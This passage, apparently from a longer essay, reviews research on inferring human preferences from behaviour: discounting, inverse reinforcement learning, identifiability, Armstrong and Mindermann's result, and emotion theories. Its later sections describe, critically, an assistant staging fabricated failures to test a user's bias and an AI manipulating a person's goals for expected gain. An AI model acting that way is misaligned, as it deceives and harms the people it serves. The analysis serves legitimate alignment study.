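value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

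People may or may not foresee these reversals. In the paper's scenarios, characters walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the nearer shop. Evans and colleagues call her Naive, because she does not predict that she will give in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. They call her Sophisticated, because she expects the temptation and plans around it.

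Their program models many possible people, each with a different combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and updates by Bayes' rule. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's route could also mean that she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed.

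In another scenario, someone eats doughnuts on two trips and reaches the café by the long route on a third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and must treat the third trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the character knew the town well and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding it as the best for Beth's. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds were also the program's top three, and both the people and the program favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

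In the scenario with three trips, 54 per cent of 50 people concluded that the character preferred the café. The paper presents this as close to the program's 59 per cent, but 27 out of 50 is barely distinguishable from guessing. The result is more useful as evidence that people don't simply count visits, since everyone would then have answered doughnuts.

Participants in these experiments judged the preferences of invented characters. The program's agreement with their judgments suggests that it reasons about others much as people do, but its inferences could not be checked against anyone's actual preferences. Evans and colleagues called for standards other than human judgment.

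The same biases can affect AI systems trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers commonly use the two-option version of the noisy-choice formula to turn these choices into a reward function. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that the people choosing may give too much weight to losses and immediate rewards, especially under time pressure.

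### Limited foresight and attention

Researchers have since fitted more realistic human models to real behaviour. The standard method assumes that people consider all the future consequences of an act. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that people look a limited number of steps ahead, depending on the situation. Its system trains several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10. Another component then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

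The researchers tested the system on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking in a driving simulation. In situations absent from its training data, it correctly predicted the pedestrians' next action 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 72 and 63 per cent.

A program that copied people's acts without inferring any reward function did better than both, scoring 69 and 79 per cent. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right reward function. At the roadside, the inferred reward function favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten kinds of traffic situation compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them. The system had evidently treated their waiting as a response to the approaching cars rather than a preference for waiting. This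 is sensible, but the team had no separate measure of what participants wanted.

People also overlook things. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. With a single β, the robot would tend to conclude that she doesn't mind it coming close to them. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β. If β is 0 for the distance to people, her behaviour provides no evidence about her preference for that distance, and the robot has to ask. It shows her two movements that differ in their distance to people, tells her to focus on that and asks which she prefers.

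In simulations, this approach recovered the true reward function faster than the standard one, with an average advantage of 13 per cent after five questions. In a study with 12 people, both the better-targeted questions and the explanations improved the result. The researchers had told participants which four goals to pursue, so the study tested whether the robot could recover a known objective and did not discover anyone's own preferences. The explanations left one participant unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and in the simulations, questions about a single feature did not teach the robot how to balance it against others.

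### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that people already know how much they value each option. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. In a purely theoretical paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person from her choices alone, without seeing how rewarding she found each one.

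The results depend on how she learns. One assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per choice (the reward she loses by not choosing the best option) shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify her favourite almost as well as she can by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the observer's total regret from these guesses exceeds hers by at most 1.

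But the observer cannot in general learn the rest of her ranking. Suppose she watches only thrillers. She may love thrillers and get nothing from other genres, or she may like every genre equally, and in both cases her regret is zero. Any guess will be substantially wrong in at least one of these cases, and observing more of her choices won't help. If the service runs out of thrillers, the observer will not know what to suggest.

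The other assumption is that she follows the noisy-choice formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then record how often she chooses each option and work backwards, as the learner in the cake example got ln 4 from a ratio of 4 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error falls towards zero.

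This is possible because she makes mistakes. When she occasionally chooses films she likes less, she reveals how much less she likes them, whereas a viewer who never made a mistake would reveal only her favourite. The proof also requires the observer to know β, and its guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues believe that an observer could also closely predict how often such a person would choose each option, but they have not proved it. They concede that the formula is a poor model of limited human reasoning, since following it exactly would require a perfect estimate of every reward.

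### Several values and their weights

A single reward function does not show why a person prefers one option to another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover several values and how much weight each person gives them. In their example, a driver chooses between a short, congested route through a city and a slightly slower motorway route that uses much less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets these totals:

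city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

A driver who cares more about saving time than saving fuel may still take the motorway if the city route is only slightly quicker and uses far more fuel. An observer who looked only at which value her choice favoured would wrongly conclude that she cares more about saving fuel.

Experts first compare pairs of journeys and say how much better one is than the other according to each value. The system learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value.

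The method requires strong assumptions. Someone must already have listed the relevant values, and everyone must broadly agree on what they mean. A journey's score on a value must be the sum of the scores of its parts. People must combine values as a weighted sum, with no negative weights, and choose rationally based on the total, so the method makes no allowance for temptation or false beliefs. Under these assumptions, the team proves that if exact expert comparisons link all the journeys in a set, the learned functions rank those journeys correctly whatever weights a person has.

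The researchers tested the method on artificial agents in two simulations. In the first, firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and the method recovered their weights almost exactly. In the second, drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights produced the same routes, because the quicker roads also tended to use less fuel. If electric cars weakened that link, the routes could differ. The test was easier than real life, because the researchers gave the method each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its behaviour.

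An earlier study by the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), did use real people. It analysed the answers of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each said nine times which of two journeys they would prefer. The system matched 80.7 per cent of the average traveller's choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5 per cent with three groups. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost.

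The system was not given people's reasons for travelling, but the groups were consistent with them. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that cared about time, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the group that cared about cost, compared with 8 per cent of the sample.

The meaning of comfort is less certain. The researchers defined the more comfortable journey as the one with fewer changes and more frequent trains, without asking the travellers what comfort meant to them. In the 28 per cent of cases where neither journey was better on both counts, they let the system decide which was more comfortable. When the system used one set of weights for everyone, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this freedom was the reason. In the cases left to the system, "comfort" may partly have meant whatever best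 predicted people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that a society shares the meaning of its values and that groups differ only in how they weigh them. It gives medicine as an example of a field where such agreement exists.

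## When the same behaviour fits several preferences

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would determine its value. Enough coin tosses would reveal how often a coin lands heads, because each possible rate would produce a different share of heads in the long run, but they wouldn't reveal the year the coin was minted. A person's preferences are identifiable from their choices only if different preferences would eventually lead to different choices.

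The woman who chose between cake and fruit shows how easily this condition fails. Her evening and shopping choices together favoured the temptation model, but only because the learner assumed that nothing swayed her in the shop. Without that assumption, two accounts fit her choices equally well:

- She prefers fruit by 0.85. In the evening, the sight of cake adds a temptation of 2.23.
- She prefers cake by 1.39. In the shop, where neighbours can see her basket, embarrassment adds 2.23 in favour of fruit.

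Both accounts predict that she will choose cake on 80 per cent of evenings and fruit on 70 per cent of shopping trips, so even fifty years of such choices would not change the odds between the two accounts.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that what choices reveal about rewards depends on assumptions about people's options and information. The effects of anything the model leaves out can end up in the inferred reward. If the model leaves out drivers' beliefs, for example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed will appear to dislike bridges.

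### Ambiguities that new situations can settle

Some ambiguities are harmless. Adding 10 to the reward for every dessert, for example, changes nothing about which one she prefers.

Some differences between possible preferences matter only when circumstances change. Suppose a woman can take the bus to work, which is worth 1 to her, or walk there through a park, and she usually walks. She might value being in the park at 2 and the walking at 0, or the walking at 2 and the park at 0. Both accounts fit her behaviour until the council turns the park into a building site. Then the first predicts that she will take the bus, and the second that she will keep walking.

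*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the rule behind this example. A learner can assign any number to each situation. If it then changes each act's reward by adding the number for the situation the act leads to and subtracting the number for the situation it starts from, the predicted behaviour stays the same. If the person discounts the future, the added number is discounted too. In the example, giving the park the number 2 moves the reward from being in the park to walking there.

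Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting unknowns. With ten situations and two possible acts in each, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour consists of ten probabilities. The person's rewards, beliefs about where each act leads and patience involve more than 200 unknown numbers. Rawat and Rust also describe a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, because it sets the reward for each act to the logarithm of that act's probability. This function assumes that people like each act exactly as much as they tend to do it, and it doesn't show what they would do if the world changed.

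Observing a person in a second environment, where her actions have different consequences, can settle this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing her in two environments identifies her rewards up to a constant if the consequences differ enough. The proof assumes that she follows the noisy-choice formula, so it does not apply if she makes systematic mistakes.

### Any preference can fit any behaviour

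Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals about a person whose degree of rationality is unknown. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses, so it is another name for the human model. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

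"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

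The table applies their argument to a simplified version of the cake example, in which the woman always eats cake in the evening and always buys fruit in the shop.

| Account | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Fruit over cake | Sensibly in the shop, but gives in when she sees cake |
| Fully rational | Cake in the evening, fruit in the shop | Always takes what she values most |
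| Fully anti-rational | Fruit in the evening, cake in the shop | Always takes what she values least |
| No preferences | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |
| Tempted, reversed | Cake over fruit | Acts as a tempted person with the opposite preference would |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they imply different ways for an assistant to act. An assistant that acted on the anti-rational account would take away her cake in the evening and her fruit in the shop. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

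### Why the simplest account is not the sensible one

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Only the first account in the table seems sensible, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to select it.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour has 1,000 lines (an invented figure). Every account also reproduces her behaviour when its planner is run on its reward function, so no account can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The account without preferences needs those lines plus one that sets every reward to zero. The fully rational account needs the same 1,000 lines plus a few that give a reward of 1 to whatever the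 program does and 0 to everything else. Both are about as short as an account can be.

The sensible account seems to need more information, because besides predicting what she does, it must record which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. An account of these people would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and each kind of product, but their behaviour alone does not determine how much of what they would pay comes from bias and how much from preference.

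This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple formula. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if the sensible account were among the shortest, the reversed account would be too.

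Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting the program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme accounts, but not mixtures of them. Program length also depends on the programming language. A language with short built-in commands for "want" and "give in to temptation" might favour the sensible account, but its designer would then have supplied the assumption.

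*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that people who appeal to Occam's razor rarely define simplicity precisely, and that its relevance to decisions is unclear. That objection applies here. Simplicity may be a good guide to what will happen next, but all five accounts make the same prediction and differ only on what would be good for her.

### A distorted user and a different world

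Armstrong and Mindermann allow for every kind of irrationality. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the observer knows how a person learns and chooses, and is unsure only whether that person perceives results correctly.

The simulated user faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown chances of success. After each result, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She then chooses each option with the probability she assigns to its being the best. The observer sees her choices but not their results.

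Suppose she has frequent colds and two remedies to choose from. Remedy A shortens a cold 70 per cent of the time and remedy B 30 per cent. She believes that a cold must get worse before it gets better, so she often misjudges the results. When a remedy has worked, she thinks so only 30 per cent of the time, and when it has failed, she thinks it worked 80 per cent of the time. The success rate she perceives is:

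perceived rate = 0.3 × true rate + 0.8 × (1 − true rate)

remedy A: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.45

remedy B: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.65

She will therefore come to prefer remedy B. A second woman, who judges results perfectly, would behave in the same way if remedy A really worked 45 per cent of the time and remedy B 65 per cent. Both women would form the same impressions, and so make the same choices, with the same probabilities. An assistant should recommend remedy A to the first woman and leave the second alone, but it couldn't tell from their purchases which of them it was serving.

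Biechy and colleagues proved that no method based only on choices can do better than guessing here. They also simulated six versions of the problem, one of which used these figures of 30 and 80 per cent. Standard machine-learning classifiers and an estimate of the best possible statistical rule were each correct about half the time.

How much this matters depends on the distortion. The gap she perceives between the remedies equals the true gap multiplied by the share of successes she recognises minus the share of failures she mistakes for successes. Here that is 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5, which is negative, so she ranks the remedies in the wrong order. If she recognised successes 75 per cent of the time and mistook failures for successes 15 per cent of the time, she would perceive rates of 57 and 33 per cent and still favour remedy A. An assistant that bought her favourite would then be right whether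 or not she was biased, although it might underestimate how much extra it was worth paying for remedy A.

The proof also requires that the observer not know how well the remedies work. An assistant that knew from clinical trials that remedy A succeeds 70 per cent of the time could rule out the second woman. In the simulations, an observer who saw the results as well as the choices could tell the two kinds of user apart.

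### Making chosen options fail

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, causes more distortion as a person becomes more confident. Biechy and colleagues proved that a user with a strong form of this bias may settle on a worse option and never leave it. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much reward over 1,000 choices as unbiased ones.

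An observer can expose this bias by making the chosen option fail. Suppose a user is as confident in an option as if she had seen it succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to work 83 per cent of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user would now expect it to work 5 times in 22, or 23 per cent of the time, and would probably switch to another option. A user who counted every failure as a success would expect it to work 21 times in 22, or 95 per cent of the time, and would keep choosing it.

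In simulations that began with this level of confidence, a test that forced users to keep choosing the same option needed 16 failures to classify them correctly 95 per cent of the time. When users could choose freely and the observer only made that option fail, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had about 10 failures instead of 16.

Biechy and colleagues do not know whether simply watching a user for long enough could reveal confirmation bias. They also have not worked out which interventions would reveal a fixed distortion, like that of the woman with the colds. Forcing failures does not help if the user overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, because an unbiased user would react in the same way. They suggest that data from many users who share the same world might make it possible to classify most of them without any intervention. All their users were simulated,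 and real people also act from habit, dislike risk and change their goals.

Biechy and colleagues accept that testing people with 16 failures in a row would frustrate them and drive them away. If an assistant secretly disabled someone's cold remedy, that person would also stay ill for longer. The researchers want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would allow tests only when people consent, little is at stake, and people can check the evidence against their beliefs. They add that a user who sticks to her choice may be right, and that detecting a bias does not correct it.

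These conditions rule out the analysed method, which turns real successes into failures. Consent is also a problem, because a user who knows that the assistant may be staging failures has good reason to ignore them. An unbiased user might therefore carry on and look biased. Medical trials offer a partial solution, in which patients agree in advance not to know whether they are taking a drug or a placebo. The woman with the colds could agree to take unlabelled remedies for a winter, write down how long each cold lasted, and then look at the labels. Nobody would deceive her, and she would learn the answer too. This suits repeated choices with measurable results, but not a choice of career.

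### Beliefs as a further unknown

An observer may be unable to predict an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied an observer who sees an AI system's decisions and their results, and wants to know what the system will do in other environments. The system maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

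In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two different models of how the disease works that both fit the existing records exactly. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at the same level. The table shows the success rates that follow from the models' equations.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
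|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% |

An AI that had learned the first model would choose treatment A for patients on the second drug, while an AI that had learned the second model would choose treatment B. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict its choice.

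Bellot and colleagues also prove that the observer can sometimes rule out a decision, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. Behaviour also can't show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group.

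These results are about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets the assumptions. People meet the assumptions less well, so people are presumably harder to predict.

For people, the goal is usually unknown too. Rawat and Rust treat inferring preferences and beliefs as a joint problem, in which a researcher generally has to assume one to infer the other. Professional tennis is a rare case where the goal is clear, because a server wants to win the game. Researchers could therefore use the directions of players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances after each kind of serve. Economists more often do the reverse, assuming that people's beliefs are correct and inferring their rewards.

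Even then they need a reference point, such as one act in every situation whose reward they already know. A study of people reading serial fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly but get the rewards wrong.

### Shared human nature

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, although the same proofs apply to them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" include ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine with the same assumptions, whether built in or learned, should be able to infer preferences as people do.

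The reply works well against the strangest accounts. If everyone has the same planner, the account without preferences fails when two people behave differently in the same situation, because a planner that ignores rewards would make them act alike. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational account, since everyone might be anti-rational and want different things. But that account implies that people value hunger, pain and loneliness and fail to get them only through incompetence, and few would object to a machine that assumed otherwise.

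Human nature helps less with subtler questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nearly everyone would agree that the woman with the cake is not secretly trying to make herself miserable, but sensible people may disagree about whether she is tempted in the evening or embarrassed in the shop.

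### Evidence other than choices

Another reply is that a learner need not rely on choices alone. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one very unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and trust his confidence. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either would explain her call.

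If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show which preference she had. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the reader would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents what.

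Asking Alice is easier. But her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Alice would give the wrong one. So asking helps only if people usually know what they want and say so. This assumption is much more plausible than most, but it sometimes fails, as with the cocaine users who said they were pressing two buttons equally while favouring the one that delivered the drug.

Every other kind of evidence also needs an assumption to connect it to preferences. Using a smile as evidence assumes that smiles usually indicate pleasure, and using a published finding about how strongly sweets tempt people assumes that it applies to this person. Combining different kinds of evidence helps because one assumption can be wrong while the others hold. If the woman's choices in the shop, her words and her face after eating cake all suggest that she prefers fruit, anyone who claims she really prefers cake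 has to explain why all three are misleading. Observation alone still doesn't settle which she prefers, but the assumptions needed to settle it are easier to defend.

### Knowing enough to decide

An assistant may not need to know a person's whole reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish three standards for an inferred reward function. From weakest to strongest, it could recommend the right act, predict how often the person will choose each option, or match all of the person's rewards. The new film subscriber's choices revealed her favourite genre but not how she ranked the rest, so an observer can in general meet only the weakest standard.

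*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems trained on people's comparisons between answers. These systems can be useful even though the comparisons identify the reward only partly, and only for the range of cases that people compared. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

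A practical rule is for the system to list the explanations that still fit the behaviour and work out the best action under each. If the same action is best under all of them, the system goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks or chooses something acceptable under all of them. An assistant booking a restaurant that serves both cake and fruit doesn't need to know which the woman prefers, but it would need to know if it could order only one dessert for her fridge.

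The rule works only if someone has already removed the absurd accounts from the list. If the anti-rational account remains, whatever is best under the rational account is worst under the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if we assume nothing about a person's rationality, then for anything the system does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

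The rule is also least useful in new circumstances. While the park is open, a system would recommend the same route under either account of the woman who walks to work. The two accounts lead to different recommendations only when the park closes, which is when she might want advice. It then makes sense for the system to ask her, and the more a system changes the world, the more often it will have to ask.

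### Whether there is a fact to find

Some philosophers would deny that the learner is missing anything. Bellot and colleagues start from Daniel Dennett's view that people explain behaviour by describing agents as if they had certain beliefs and goals. For example, we can describe a bear as hibernating as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, which is useful because it predicts what bears do. If human preferences are also part of a useful description, there may be no fact about them beyond the best interpretation of what a person does, so if two interpretations were equally good, neither would be wrong.

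A would-be emigrant who cannot rank political freedom against material security may have no hidden ranking to discover. If so, a system that reported one would be making it up.

It is less convincing as a general answer. Calling an account "best" requires a standard, and predictive accuracy cannot be that standard, because the five accounts of the woman with the cake predict equally well. An interpreter could choose the account that portrays her as mostly sensible, but that is again a normative assumption. Some of the facts at issue also do not seem to depend on interpretation. For example, whether she enjoys the taste of cake seems to be a fact about her experience, however anyone describes her choices.

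The view also has trouble with manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can change what a person does, mildly through manipulative advertising or drastically through drugs or brain surgery. Afterwards, the person may have a new goal and be pursuing it rationally, or she may have the same goal as before and the AI may have stopped her from acting on it. Her behaviour fits both explanations. If only the best interpretation of her present behaviour counts, there is no reason to prefer the second.

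They show that a system may have a reason to manipulate her even if it thinks the first account very unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original goal. The AI could instead give her a goal so easy to satisfy that the result would be worth 2,000 if the new goal counted as really hers, but nothing by her original goal. If the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new goal counts, manipulating her has an expected value of 20.

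A defender of Dennett's view could answer that an interpretation must cover her whole life, including what she would have said about the manipulation beforehand. That would count against the AI if her earlier judgment has more authority than her later one, but after the manipulation she would say that it does not.

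## Assumptions about human nature, written in or learned

Behaviour alone is not enough to work out what people want, so any system that learns human values must start with some assumptions about people. Designers can write these in or have the system learn some of them from other evidence.

Sarma and Hay propose writing facts about emotion into the system. They informally divide human values into a part shared with other mammals, a part that comes from human cognition, and a part that comes from several thousand years of social and cultural history. The system would start with the mammalian part and work out the rest by observing people and studying literature, films and the internet.

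### Seven emotional systems

The starting point is the work of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. He and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems that all mammals share, and traced them mostly to evolutionarily old regions deep beneath the cortex. The right-hand column below adds invented examples of what a household robot might expect.

| System | What it drives | What the robot might expect |
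|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, and searching for food or safety | People get restless when nothing new happens |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat | Blocking someone's way may anger them |
| Fear | Freezing, then fleeing | A crash in the night will upset the family |
| Lust | Courtship and reproduction | Couples want privacy |
| Care | Tenderness towards offspring and loved ones | A parent will lose sleep over a sick child |
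| Panic/grief | Distress at separation | A child will suffer if the pet disappears |
| Play | Lighthearted contact that builds bonds and skills | Shrieks during a pillow fight are not calls for help |

Sarma and Hay argue that a learner with a more accurate starting point needs fewer examples, so it does less harm while it learns. The robot that watched a child carry the family pet to bed needed only that scene to go from 40 to about 91 per cent sure that the family loved the animal. A robot with no notion of attachment might begin at 1 in 10,000 and need five such scenes to become as sure. With the scores used in that example, it would never see those scenes, because on the first evening it would be sure enough that the family did not love the animal to cook it without telephoning anyone.

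The risk is that the starting list leaves out a human value, because a system that gives a value zero probability can never learn it. Keeping a promise to someone who has died, for example, has no obvious counterpart in other mammals. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay revised the list to add reward systems unique to humans, such as family membership, group affiliation and storytelling. They also suggested that the mammalian part might include curiosity and learning skills.

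The scheme might also give too little weight to some cultural values. Sarma and Hay suggest that some of these values might not survive in a world that had solved the problems behind them, much as behaviour that keeps a family alive in a war zone becomes unnecessary in peacetime. That is reasonable for rationing, but a family may treasure a religious fast whose original purpose nobody remembers, and a learner might undervalue the fast if it classed it as a historical accident.

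Sarma and Hay ran no experiment, but they suggest that researchers could one day infer goals from large collections of videos and compare the results for humans, other mammals and non-mammals. This would be a useful test, although the program would need its own assumptions about how each species turns goals into behaviour. If those assumptions came from Panksepp, the results would probably confirm his theory.

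### If emotions are constructed

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues that the brain constructs emotions rather than containing them ready-made. According to her theory of constructed emotion, people are born with a general sense of how their body is doing, which varies in pleasantness and intensity. The brain turns this sense into fear, grief or anger by interpreting it through past experience, using concepts that children learn largely from the people and language around them. A pounding heart may be felt as dread before an operation and as excitement before a race.

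Barrett accepts that mammals have circuits for freezing and attacking, but she argues that these are not circuits for fear and anger, since a frightened person may freeze, run, fight or make a joke. Panksepp held that the old circuits produce the raw feelings and that later mental development builds on them.

If Barrett is right, the learner would start with something like pleasantness, intensity and the needs of the body instead of seven emotions. It would have to find out which emotions a community recognises before it could work out who was feeling them. It would learn less about people from evidence on rats and more from evidence on language. Culture would also help to make the emotions themselves, rather than being a late addition to a finished set.

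Panksepp's and Barrett's theories both predict that the family will feel terrible if the cat disappears, which is enough reason for the robot to leave it alone. The theories would lead to different actions if the cat died of old age and the robot wanted to help. A robot built on Panksepp's systems would treat the family's distress as a response to separation and offer company. One built on Barrett's theory would first have to learn whether this family understood the feeling as grief, guilt, or relief mixed with sadness.

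A cautious designer could give some probability to both theories. The learner would then need more evidence about each household, but it could still learn if one theory turned out to be wrong. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that their fields contain competing theories and leave them for later work. Sarma and colleagues have also called for new attempts to replicate the findings about emotion that the approach depends on.

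### Preferences in people's heads

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any preference can fit any behaviour. Armstrong has proposed getting round this theorem by looking for preferences in how a person thinks. Someone who decides not to walk down an alley in case she gets mugged is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, and its weight is how strongly she feels about the difference. The theorem does not apply to these comparisons because it concerns behaviour, and they happen inside the brain. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as preferences is still a normative assumption.

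Future brain scans might detect such comparisons directly. Until then, a system could ask questions in circumstances where people are likely to answer honestly. Armstrong would keep the questions short and close to a person's ordinary thoughts, because long questioning can create new preferences. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where ideas that usually go together no longer do.

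The system would then combine the partial preferences into one utility function. Suppose, with invented weights, that the woman who chooses between cake and fruit gives these answers:

- When she imagines cake this evening, she looks forward to the taste (3 in favour of cake).
- When she imagines a month of eating fruit, she expects to feel healthier (2 in favour of fruit).
- When she imagines caring less about sweet things, she likes the idea.

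The last answer is a preference about her preferences. Armstrong's method uses such answers to raise or lower the weights of the others. If this one cuts the weight of cake's taste by half, cake scores 1.5 and fruit wins. If it cuts the weight by a fifth, cake scores 2.4 and wins. Armstrong accepts that his method leaves many such choices open and hopes that they will rarely matter much. The same choice matters more when someone's wish to be less attached to her family conflicts with her love for them.

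The method can correct for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system records that he wants happiness and respect, and it steers him away if the relationship would bring neither. The method does not correct for bad character, so a cruel person's utility function would be cruel. Armstrong also expects that almost anyone would reject a machine's account of what they really preferred.

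### Whether a theory of mind needs building in

Armstrong also claims that designers will have to build in a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. People use it without effort but cannot easily explain how it works. He appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easiest is often hardest to program, and concludes that machines will not acquire the skill unless someone deliberately gives it to them.

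Recognising a cat in a photograph is just as instinctive, though, and general learning methods do it better than hand-written rules. Armstrong has conceded that such methods might also work for theory of mind, given suitable training data.

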